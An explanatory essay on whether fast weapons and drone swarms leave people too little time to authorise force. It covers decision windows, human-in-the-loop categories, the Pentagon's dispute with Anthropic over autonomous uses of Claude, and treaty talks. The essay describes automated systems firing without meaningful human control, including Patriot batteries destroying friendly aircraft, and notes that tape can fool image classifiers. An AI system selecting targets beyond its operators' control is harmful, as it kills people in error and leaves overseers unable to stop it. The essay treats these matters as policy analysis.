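# Hypersonic weapons, drone swarms and rapid replacement: how much time is left for human decisions in combat

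## The argument and the terms it uses

Many soldiers, officials and scholars think that hypersonic weapons, drone swarms and the rapid replacement of lost machines leave people too little time to decide on the use of force. The subject is part of the wider debate about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. It covers missile defence, drone warfare and the software armed forces use to find targets. The practical question is which decisions people still have time to make in combat, and who or what should make the others.

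The argument is that weapons arrive sooner than before, more of them arrive at once, and the attacker replaces its losses faster, so the pressure does not ease after the first wave. People on the defending side therefore have less time for each decision. Zweibelson (2023), in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, lists hypersonic weapons, swarms, 3D printers and cloud networks together as one new threat. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, attributes the time pressure mainly to software and argues that as targeting cycles shrink from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds, the side under attack loses its chance to adapt.

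Each step is plausible enough. The trouble lies in the word "time", which changes its meaning from one step to the next.

### Warning, attention and approval

Warning time is the minutes or seconds between detecting a particular weapon and its impact. It depends mostly on the weapon's distance and speed. A defender can gain some time by detecting the weapon earlier, but not by adding staff.

Attention is the time a person can give to each of many targets, and it depends heavily on the number of staff. In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck 1,000 targets on the opening day, according to US Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. A single officer checking them in sequence around the clock would have had 86 seconds for each, while a hundred teams sharing the work would have had nearly two and a half hours. Planners normally prepare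 an opening day's targets well beforehand, so the figure alone doesn't show how carefully anyone checked them. It does show that an attacker can leave its own staff too little time for each target even when no incoming missile is forcing them to hurry. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 had a similar worry.

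Defenders run short of attention too. Saturation is the military term for an attack with more weapons than a defence can handle in the time it has. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, along with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. That averages about 170 drones a day, and an attacker gains by launching many at once. A Shahed flies at roughly the speed of a light aircraft, so the difficulty for defenders is the number of them.

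Approval time is the weeks or months in which officials test and approve a new weapon or a new version of its software. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the United States, requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A version with substantially different algorithms or targets must pass both reviews again, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive them in urgent cases. Officials now describe such delays in combat terms. In October 2026 a spokesperson for the US counter-drone task force contrasted a "slow-moving bureaucracy" with a "fast-moving threat", as quoted by Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. News had come two days earlier that the Pentagon was setting up an Autonomous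 Warfare Command, partly because its purchasing system lags behind the technology, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*.

Those may be good reasons to reform procurement, but they have little to do with the seconds an operator has to decide whether to fire at a drone. That time is the same whether officials took six weeks or six years to approve the gun.

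### Missiles, swarms, printers and networks

A hypersonic weapon is a missile that flies faster than five times the speed of sound (Mach 5), or about a mile (1.6 kilometres) a second, and manoeuvres within the atmosphere for much of its flight. The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, describes two types. A boost-glide vehicle is accelerated by a rocket and then glides to its target without power. A hypersonic cruise missile uses an air-breathing engine during its flight.

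A hypersonic glide vehicle's ability to change course is more novel than its speed, which gets more attention. The vehicle takes minutes to cover a distance that takes an aircraft or a subsonic cruise missile hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), but it travels no faster than the warhead of a ballistic missile of comparable range. US sensors would probably detect the launch, as they would for any ballistic missile, but the people watching would still not know where the weapon was going because it could change course.

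A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another. Many drones flying at once are not a swarm if a separate crew flies each one, though writers often blur this distinction. Husain (2021), in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, uses the word for at least 36 Israeli-made Harop drones that Azerbaijan could launch together from the trucks shown in a military music video. A launch of that size could saturate a defence, but its size doesn't show whether the drones coordinate. In Ukraine, each drone mostly has its own crew. According to CSIS, a single small strike drone takes three to six people: a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer for the payload and a commander who makes the decision. A true swarm would have more drones than operators. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that Anduril, a US arms company, already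 advertises hunting teams of drones under one operator.

Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, makes parts layer by layer from a digital design. It appeals to armies because a workshop near the front can print a spare part, or an altered one, without waiting for a factory.

A cloud network is a set of remote computers that store and process data for many users, so units far apart can work from the same data and receive the same software. Ukraine's battle-management software, Delta, is one example of shared data in use. According to CSIS, it began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines feeds from drones, commercial satellites and acoustic sensors with reports that civilians send through chatbots. Printers and networks can affect a person's decision time only indirectly, by changing how many machines an army has or how fast information about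 them moves.

### Boyd's cycle and a person's place in it

Military writers usually describe decisions in battle with a cycle that John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, devised for air combat during the Cold War. A pilot observes another aircraft, orients by working out what it is and what it is about to do, decides on a manoeuvre, and acts. By then the situation has changed and the pilot starts again. The cycle is commonly called the OODA loop, after the initials of its four steps. *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, explains that a pilot who completes the loop faster than the opponent keeps the opponent reacting.

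Boyd cared about adaptability as well as speed, though people who cite him for speed tend to leave out adaptability. Deciding quickly does not help a pilot who has mistaken a friendly aircraft for a hostile one. The cycle also repeats at every scale. Husain describes small loops inside larger ones, which suit machines because machines can run many in parallel. From this, he and the retired general John Allen developed the idea of "hyperwar", in which people have almost no part in the cycle.

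Short of that, a person can have three places in it.

A weapon with a human in the loop needs a person's approval before it attacks. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the company's Altius drones work this way in the field. They can recognise and track a target unaided, but the operator makes the final decision. Anduril has also marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", and Just Security sensibly concludes that a weapon's category depends on how an army uses it as well as on what it can do.

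With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The usual example is Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships. American Security Project's *Hyperwar* describes how Phalanx, in its autonomous mode, picks out targets by radar, assesses the threat and fires.

With a human out of the loop, the system attacks and no person can intervene in time. Israel's Harpy, a drone that seeks out and destroys enemy radars, has been able to attack this way since the early 1990s.

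Whether a person is "on" or "out of" the loop depends on how much time they have to intervene. Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think*, summarising a 2015 paper by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, counts a person as on the loop even when the weapon must fire faster than they can react, because they can still stop further firing, though they can't prevent damage from the first burst. The Department of Defense sets a stricter test for the weapons it calls operator-supervised: the operator must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The same gun and operator might pass that test against a slow drone and fail it against a fast missile.

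Some lawyers would drop the term "loop". DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that it suited simple, linear systems and is no longer useful. The argument has some merit. A decision-support system, software that finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to a person, keeps a human in the loop by definition, yet it may have largely determined the outcome before the person sees a list. The terms are still in common use, and they cause the most confusion when people mistake them for rules. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive that sets out this policy within 90 days.

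### The decision window

The decision window is the time between having enough information to decide and the last moment at which the decision can take effect. For a defender who means to shoot down an incoming weapon, a simple formula gives its length:

decision window = (detection distance ÷ closing speed) − time to confirm the track − time to pass the order − flight time of the interceptor

Detection distance is how far away the weapon is when a sensor first picks it up. Closing speed is the rate at which that distance shrinks. Dividing the distance by the speed gives the time from detection to impact, and the remaining terms are subtracted from it. Confirming the track means taking enough readings to be sure that the object is real and hostile, and to know roughly where it is heading. The order then has to travel from the person who decides to the launcher. Last, the interceptor needs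 time to reach the weapon. If the defender responds in another way, such as moving a vehicle or sending people to shelter, the time for that replaces the interceptor's flight time.

In an example with invented round numbers, 300 seconds pass between detection and impact and the three deductions add up to 120, which leaves the person 180 seconds to decide. If the weapon flies twice as fast, the time from detection to impact falls to 150 seconds but the deductions stay the same, so the person has only 30 seconds, and the window has shrunk by five-sixths. If better radar and communications then cut the deductions by a minute, the person has 90 seconds. A weapon that changes course shortens the window even at the same speed, because the defender needs longer to work out where it is going.

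If the result is zero or less, no decision made after detection can matter. The only human decision left is advance authorisation, in which, before a fight, a person permits a machine to attack within stated limits of target, place and time.

The formula is deliberately crude. It assumes a constant speed and a single shot, and it covers only one weapon at a time. If twenty arrive together and one person must judge each in turn, that person's attention has to be divided, and a window of 180 seconds leaves nine seconds for each weapon. The formula omits the enemy's rate of production and the Pentagon's approval process. It also describes only the defender's problem. The side that launches a hypersonic weapon usually chooses when to do so, and Watson observes that the weapon's use still depends on deliberate targeting cycles and established command authority.

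### An old practice

Armed forces have long dealt with having too little time for human decisions by delegating some of them to machines. Phalanx, the Navy's Aegis combat system, the Army's Patriot air defence batteries and Harpy-class drones have been in service for decades, and each can, under defined conditions, select and attack targets without a person firing every shot. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, criticises the political and legal debate for often treating such autonomy as something still to come.

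In 2012, the Department of Defense adopted a policy that allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed installations and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", so long as they did not select people as targets. The 2023 directive exempts such weapons from senior review if they attack equipment. It extends the exemption to weapons that are not at the base they protect and to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

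There is solid precedent for handing decisions to automated systems, but only for local defence, mostly against incoming machines, with a supervisor present. Opinions differ on whether that precedent extends to an attacking swarm or to software that chooses what to bomb.

Some argue that machines should make the decisions people are too slow to make, because a force that waits for human approval will lose. Others think a person should approve each attack even when the delay puts their force at a disadvantage, because human judgment matters more than the time lost. A third group wants humans to set the targets, area and duration in advance and let the machine act within those limits. Sceptics reply that the shortage of time is exaggerated, and that much of it comes from how armed forces choose to fight.

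They disagree on questions that evidence can at least partly answer. How much warning do hypersonic weapons leave, compared with earlier ballistic missiles? How many machines can one person supervise before the supervision becomes a formality? Do rapid production and cloud networks shorten decisions in combat, or only the time between one design and the next? When people judge targets in a hurry, do they judge well enough to justify waiting for their approval? Do faster decisions make accidental escalation more likely?

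## The case for letting machines decide when people are too slow

John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur, made the boldest version of this case in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* in 2017. They called this future kind of conflict "hyperwar". Kasapoğlu (2025), in *Hyperwar, artificial intelligence, and Homo sapiens*, summarises their prediction that human decision-making will nearly disappear from the OODA loop, and that autonomous swarms, fast networks and AI-driven cyber weapons will play the leading part in the fighting.

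Husain and Allen expect "the minimization of human decision-making" in most of what it takes to wage war. People would still give broad instructions, presumably about the aim of an operation. Machines would then plan the operation, carry it out and adapt the plan, making thousands of individual decisions without further human input. They think this kind of war would be new in both its speed and its concurrency, meaning that many actions happen at once. A headquarters can make only as many decisions in parallel as it has people with the authority to make them, a limit that doesn't apply to software.

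They expected the losing side to fare about as well as Saddam Hussein's army did against stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons. That comparison accounts for much of the argument's strength, because a government might accept a slightly less effective military on principle to keep people in the cycle, but few would accept a rout. The war in Ukraine has so far only partly borne out the prediction. Kasapoğlu, who thinks warfare is heading towards hyperwar, observed in mid-2025 that drones had produced a new class of human operators with very high kill rates rather than autonomous killer robots.

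### Falling behind the loop

Zweibelson, who ran an innovation group at US Space Command when he wrote his article, prefers "behind the loop" to "out of the loop". His phrase fits a person who is nominally in charge but lags behind a system that has already sensed, decided and acted.

He argues that human operators have biological limits that training cannot change, and he expects hypersonic weapons, swarms and faster replacement to push combat beyond those limits. At one point he writes that such weapons require a fully autonomous system. Two pages later he says only that autonomous weapons may be an answer, if armed forces and the politicians who oversee them accept the risks.

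He writes that people will go on dominating battlefield decisions for "the next decade or two", because most of war consists of varied situations that narrow, single-purpose AI handles badly. He wrote this in spring 2023, when he thought general AI, meaning software that matches people at any task, was decades away if it was possible at all. Readers who think it is closer have reason to expect a shorter period of human control. Much of his article also warns about superintelligent machines that people could no longer control, so it gives only limited support for handing over most combat decisions now.

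One of his historical examples is awkward for the argument. In the 1950s jet bombers became too fast for the existing methods of tracking them, so the United States built SAGE, a computer network that gathered radar reports and helped direct interceptors. It began work in 1958, but by the time its builders finished it in 1963, intercontinental missiles had made it largely obsolete. People kept the final decision throughout these changes.

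### Rivals, jamming and the cost of waiting

Supporters of delegation give three main reasons for it, and each needs its own evidence.

The most common argument is about rivals. Zweibelson writes that if his own side does not build such systems, competitors surely will. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, argues that software can shrink the observing and orienting steps of the cycle almost to nothing but can't speed up the person who decides, so the whole cycle runs at that person's pace. An opponent who removes that person from the cycle runs it orders of magnitude faster, which makes human review "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage".

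The piece supports this case with good numbers, but they come from computer security. An industry tracker called the Zero Day Clock measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. That time fell to a year in about 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. A defender who waits for someone to review each repair may well be attacked before the repair is in place. The piece has no such figures for physical combat, and it acknowledges that the case is harder to make there because a lethal mistake can't be undone. It also says only that adversaries may be willing to remove the person from the decision. Even if they do, it follows only that they will act faster, and an army whose machines fire at decoys within milliseconds will run out of missiles sooner.

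The piece is more persuasive about the value of human review. A reviewer who has neither the time nor the data to check a machine's reasoning adds delay without adding safety. A force in that position should either slow the system down enough for meaningful review or admit that the machine is deciding.

Jamming is another reason to let machines decide, though it has little to do with speed. The operator of a remotely flown drone receives its video and sends commands by radio, and a jammer drowns out the signal. Even an operator with an hour to decide can't pass on the decision. In the formula for the decision window, the time to pass the order becomes infinite, and a drone that can't act alone is useless for the attack.

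Both sides in Ukraine get round jamming by flying drones on a long fibre-optic cable, which keeps the operator in control. The other way is to let software on the drone complete the attack. A person still makes the decision if the operator picks a target before the link fails and the software only follows it for the last stretch, but the machine makes it if the software searches for a target of its own. Jamming is a strong argument for letting software follow a chosen target, but a much weaker one for letting it choose the target, unless nobody could have done so before launch.

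The third reason is that a defender who waits for human approval gets hit. If the decision window is zero or less, requiring a person to approve each shot prevents the defender from firing in time. This is the strongest of the three reasons, and a senior US official gave it in 2026 to explain a dispute with an AI company.

### Ninety seconds

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and under secretary for research and engineering, put scenarios of this kind to Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, during contract talks. He described them in an interview with the online publication Pirate Wires (2026). In one, a barrage of missiles approaches at hypersonic speed, the United States has 90 seconds to act, and there is a safe way to stop it that a person could not carry out. In another, hundreds of drones descend at night on a base where everyone is asleep, and an AI-directed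 laser could shoot them down.

He made the same point about Golden Dome, the missile shield that the Trump administration wants to place partly in orbit. He argued that it makes no sense to station people in space to spot, identify and shoot down a missile in 90 seconds. AI could also help tell a warhead from a decoy and choose which interceptor to use. On a podcast covered in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he called the risk low because the fight is in space and "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you".

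Michael gave no launch point or sensor that would let anyone check the 90 seconds, and the weapon differs between accounts. It is a barrage in one interview, a single Chinese missile in the other, and an intercontinental ballistic missile in a defence official's account reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*. The scenario is best read as an illustration, though a fair one. Ninety seconds might be long enough for a trained operator to press a button, but part of Michael's point was that the operator could not tell by eye what to shoot at.

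The talks were about the broader terms for using Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out certain uses. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace those terms with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions, those on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

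By then the demand was becoming general policy. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, the administration's newer name for the Department of Defense. It directed officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, in a subsection whose title calls for "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that in the same month Hegseth directed the military to embrace AI as though the country were at war. The policy is meant to speed up the adoption of AI and the removal of suppliers' conditions. The contract rule doesn't itself authorise a machine to fire, because separate US rules govern autonomous weapons.

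Michael said he wanted the broad wording because he could not list in advance every case that a department of three million people might meet over 20 years. By his account, Anthropic kept granting exceptions, one for the missile and another for the drone swarm, and told him to call whenever he needed another. An Anthropic spokesperson called a similar account "patently false" and said the company had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

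Who said what in the room matters less because the two versions agree on the main point. Michael himself told Pirate Wires that Anthropic was amenable on Golden Dome, so neither side wanted an operator to have to approve each shot at an incoming missile. They disagreed about the other uses that "all lawful uses" might come to include.

Anthropic's objection was about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael by email that Claude could not reliably conduct lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. In a public statement in February, Anthropic wrote that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". It added that such weapons need guardrails that do not yet exist, and that the Pentagon had not accepted its offer to work together on research to make the systems more reliable. The company did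 not object to such weapons in principle, and Amodei allowed that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence.

The Pentagon's account of its aims was less consistent. On 26 February its chief spokesman said that the Pentagon had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons and only wanted to use AI for all lawful purposes. About a week later, Michael told interviewers that he needed a dependable partner for autonomy, and SecurityWeek described a military drive to give more autonomy to swarms of armed drones and underwater vehicles. Michael said the department was writing procedures that would set the level of autonomy by the degree of risk.

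### Where the dispute stands

Hegseth gave Anthropic until the afternoon of 27 February to accept the new terms. It refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth then used two laws to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging defence systems. Anthropic challenged both designations in court and has won one case and lost the other.

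On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. It also found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the written limits on Claude and could not see directly how the military used the model.

A month later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down mid-operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, so it doesn't need a remote off switch to affect how the military's software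 works. The dissenting judge thought Congress wrote the law for saboteurs and that a supplier openly enforcing its contract didn't qualify as one.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon has not waited for the outcome. In September Michael told a defence industry conference that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers and would move the rest by the end of the month, Yang Chen reported for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. In October he said that Anthropic's return was not up for discussion, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026).

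The lawsuits turn on procurement law and free speech. They won't settle whether a machine is fit to choose targets.

### From interception to attack

People who favour delegation differ in how much they would delegate. Zweibelson says that armed forces now confine it to tasks where a malfunction carries little risk, such as shooting down rockets aimed at a base. Anthropic's position in the talks was similar: it accepted missile defence but refused lethal autonomous warfare. Michael wants at least the option of delegating, while Allen and Husain would also hand over the attack and most of the planning.

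The 90-second scenario supports letting machines intercept incoming weapons, but the argument is weaker for letting them attack. This is largely because an incoming weapon is easy to recognise. Hardly anything else flies at a military base at five times the speed of sound, so the track alone is good evidence of hostile intent. Before attacking a lorry parked beside a farmhouse, by contrast, a person or machine has to judge whether it carries ammunition, who is standing nearby, and whether the driver is trying to surrender. Zweibelson makes a similar distinction within defence. In his example, an automatic system fires at incoming rockets at once but may leave the decision to a person when something as large as an aircraft enters the defended airspace.

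An error also does more harm when an attack drone picks the wrong house and kills the people inside than when a space-based interceptor is wasted on a decoy. Michael more or less concedes this when he calls the risk low because the engagement happens in space. The sleeping base is already a harder case, since friendly aircraft may be overhead. If the Pentagon does set autonomy by risk, it should allow far less autonomy for an attack in a town than for an interception in orbit.

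The enemy also sets the defender's deadline, and the defender can't move it, while an attacker mostly sets its own. If the attacker's staff take ten more minutes over a target, it may drive away and they lose an opportunity, but a defender who delays that long may lose the base.

Supporters of wider delegation could answer that a force that only defends will eventually lose, and that machines that plan and strike faster will overwhelm an opponent who waits for approvals. This is essentially the idea of hyperwar. It may be true, but it is a claim about how wars are won and can't be derived from a missile's flight time. If an enemy's drones attack without waiting for approval, the defender needs something that can stop them in time, but its own bombers don't therefore have to pick their targets without human input. The Cipher Brief's contributor, who is sympathetic to delegation, admits that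 most autonomous systems now in use or under consideration don't yet have the test results that would justify trusting them.

When Michael complains about exceptions, he is right that no contract can list every future emergency. But a supplier's contract could cover a whole class of attacks without naming scenarios, as the US policy on defending crewed bases and vehicles already does. His better argument is about authority, and it doesn't depend on how fast weapons arrive. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department, and many people who distrust autonomous weapons would still rather have elected governments set the limits than software companies.

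The speed argument also applies to one kind of attack. A mobile launcher that is about to fire has to be destroyed within minutes or not at all, and destroying it protects the people it is aimed at. The attacker faces a deadline set by the enemy, much as a missile defender does. But because the launcher hasn't fired yet, there is no missile track to identify it, and from a distance it may look a lot like an ordinary lorry.

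## The case for keeping a human decision even when it costs time

Some people argue that a person must make each decision to kill, or at least be able to stop it, and that armed forces should accept the delay. They would have someone check a lorry that might be a missile launcher before a weapon hits it, even though a launcher will sometimes fire first. The best-known supporters of human control are the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General.

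They are asking governments to sign something narrower than that. In August 2026 Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned in a joint statement that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", which they defined as "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" (The Standard, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*). According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), they want a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that deliberately target people, along with any whose effects the operator can't predict. Other autonomous weapons, such as guns that shoot down missiles, could still be used under restrictions.

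*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants the ban to cover weapons that target people in practice as well as those designed to do so. That wording could matter a good deal, because a drone built to hit lorries also kills their drivers.

### Responsibility, accountability and error

The moral argument is about who does the killing, and it would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. An ICRC expert quoted by JURIST said such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". Stop Killer Robots calls this "digital dehumanisation" on the website that carries its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*.

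One argument for keeping a human decision is that a soldier who sees a frightened teenager in his sights may hold his fire, even where the law would let him shoot. If he does shoot, he has to live with having done it. Critics can reply that an artillery crew twenty kilometres away doesn't see its targets' faces, and that fear and anger also lead soldiers to kill people they should spare. The argument is therefore strongest for a drone operator watching the target on a screen, and weakest for a crew firing at map coordinates.

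Keeping a human decision makes it easier to hold someone legally accountable, a concern reflected in the title of Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), a news report on UN talks about autonomous weapons. If a soldier shoots someone who is surrendering, a court can try the soldier. If software picked the target, the commander may have launched the weapon in good faith, and the programmers may have finished their work years earlier. A criminal conviction usually requires proof that the accused intended the harm or knowingly risked it. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. That makes it hard to convict them for the weapon's choice of target.

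The state remains responsible for what its forces do, so the accountability gap mostly concerns individuals. The accountability argument also requires less human involvement than the moral argument. An identifiable person has to answer for an attack, but that person might be the commander who set the limits of the weapon's mission, without anyone approving each shot.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues for keeping a human decision mainly because a person can catch a machine's errors. Older systems such as Patriot follow rules that programmers wrote, so engineers can trace a failure afterwards. Newer targeting software learns from examples and can fail without warning when its surroundings change. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone footage and other imagery, first learned from material from the war in Afghanistan. When US forces tried it on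 refugee movements in Ukraine after the Russian invasion, it was of little use, and its developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine.

An enemy can cause such errors on purpose. Researchers have used a few pieces of tape to make image-recognition software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, though the tape would fool few drivers. ARI concludes that a person needs to be in a position to notice such errors.

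Yet ARI also warns that operators can't be relied on to spot the software's mistakes in real time. Both points can be true, because an operator's ability to catch mistakes depends heavily on what they see. An operator watching live video of the lorry may notice children climbing out of the back, but one who sees only a box on a map labelled "launcher" has nothing to check the machine against. A rule that requires human approval but doesn't specify what evidence the human must see could easily fail to achieve its purpose.

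If machines became better than people at telling soldiers from civilians, the concern about errors would favour letting machines decide, but the moral objection would remain. Anyone who relies on both arguments would then have to choose between fewer dead civilians and a human decision.

### Present but not in control

This case assumes that the operator is really deciding. According to ARI's summary of *Meaning-less Human Control*, a 2021 study of air defence systems, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that each addition of automation made a smaller human role seem normal, until operators were mostly approving what the machine proposed. Military doctrine still described human control, but little remained in practice.

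An operator has real control only if they have a working knowledge of how the system picks targets, understand what is happening around the target, and can question the machine's output instead of deferring to it. Extra time helps the operator question the output, but it doesn't help them understand how the software works.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet. The battery's operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The Army responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before a missile could launch. Later in the invasion, a tactical director, the officer running the engagement, ordered launchers to "ready" status, intending only to prepare them, but the system attacked automatically and destroyed another friendly aircraft. The director had taken the step the Army required,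 but either didn't know it would allow the system to fire or had forgotten in the heat of the moment.

Campaigners cite this research in support of human control, but it also implies that a treaty merely requiring a person to be present would achieve little. Armies designed these systems around a human supervisor, and the supervisor's role still shrank. Air defence allows the least time for decisions, so the pattern may be weaker where an operator has twenty minutes to study a building, but the Patriot cases cannot show whether it is.

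### Five seconds by law

In April 2026 ARI proposed that Congress require a window of at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Because the proposal's default is a human in the loop, a five-second countdown ending in an automatic shot wouldn't satisfy it. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, provided they notified Congress. Defensive systems that can't tolerate any delay would be exempt.

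ARI takes the five-second figure from experiments on how quickly people can take in a situation, and deliberately sets it near the bottom of the useful range. It considers that much time necessary but not sufficient for human judgment. Operators would also need training, displays that show the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it. ARI also wants the Pentagon to certify each AI system before awarding a contract. The supplier would have to document the system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses.

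According to ARI, an operator can't process a recommendation and override it when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, which makes five seconds sound hopeless. The most likely way to reconcile the two figures is that the ten seconds in the Tornado case ran from detection to impact, so the operator had even less time to decide. Five seconds reserved for the decision alone would probably be more than that operator had, though still very little.

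How much a delay matters depends on the target. In five seconds, a Shahed-type drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 250 metres, and a missile at Mach 5 travels about 8 kilometres. A lorry on a road at 60 kilometres an hour moves about 80 metres, and a parked one doesn't move. For most attacks, then, the delay is trivial. ARI quotes Paul Scharre making a similar point, that the person only has to authorise the target because the weapon can steer itself.

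The five-second minimum is also short enough to permit very careless review. An officer who gave every target exactly five seconds could approve 720 an hour, and would finish the 1,000 targets of the Iran war's opening day in 83 minutes. The rule wouldn't apply if aircrews then carried out the strikes, because it covers autonomous attacks, not decision-support systems. ARI's certification scheme would have to cover those systems.

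### What the exemption leaves

The exemption for time-critical defence removes the five-second minimum in the fastest cases, such as when a battery has less than ten seconds to stop what looks like an incoming missile. The minimum would therefore probably not have applied to either of the Patriot accidents, which are ARI's main evidence that human supervision fails under pressure. Certification might have helped more, if it had warned the tactical director what "ready" meant.

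Giving up the human decision in missile defense weakens the humanitarian case less than it first appears to. An incoming missile carries no people, so the moral objection to machines killing people doesn't apply to shooting it down. The danger is misidentification, and five more seconds for a human to decide won't prevent that if the missile destroys the base first.

The rule would most restrict an attack drone that loses its radio link and then searches for its own target. No approval can reach it, so the five-second minimum amounts to a ban unless a commander waives it. ARI calls jamming the strongest operational argument for autonomy, but it also thinks these attacks most need a human check, because nobody can call the weapon back.

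The rule would also be hard to apply to an attacking swarm. If twenty drones find targets at the same moment, one operator who gives each target the minimum five seconds needs 100 seconds to review them all, and the last target may have left by then. Commanders would presumably ask for waivers. If they obtained one for a whole campaign, Congress would be notified and the five-second minimum would no longer apply. ARI answers that somebody would at least have had to justify removing the person from the decision. That requirement is worth having, but it improves accountability more than the odds of catching an error.

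Much would also depend on the definition of "defensive". An army could claim that a drone hunting for missile launchers is defensive. Congress could rule out most such claims by exempting only weapons that fire at objects already in flight towards whatever they protect.

### The Geneva conference

A US law would bind only the United States, and the humanitarian campaign has long wanted a treaty. In 2023 Guterres and Spoljaric called on governments to conclude negotiations by 2026, according to NE Herald's *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*. By August 2026 they were asking governments to begin those negotiations. They said a conference due in Geneva that November offered "the clearest path available", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

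The conference reviewed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 128-member treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, and the chair proposed two years to negotiate one. The United States offered five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Britain, France and Germany suggested negotiating first and leaving the legal status open, a campaigner told Reuters (*US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, The Straits Times, 2026).

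JURIST reported that by midweek Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or were open to negotiating one. Worldwide, the campaign counts 130 supporters and about a dozen opponents, who include some of the states most likely to build these weapons.

The United States, Russia and Israel objected for much the same legal reason, that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The United States added that it preferred guidelines to binding rules. Russia cited its own working paper, which argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. None of the reported objections mentioned speed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes both Russia and the United States as wanting more freedom to develop such weapons.

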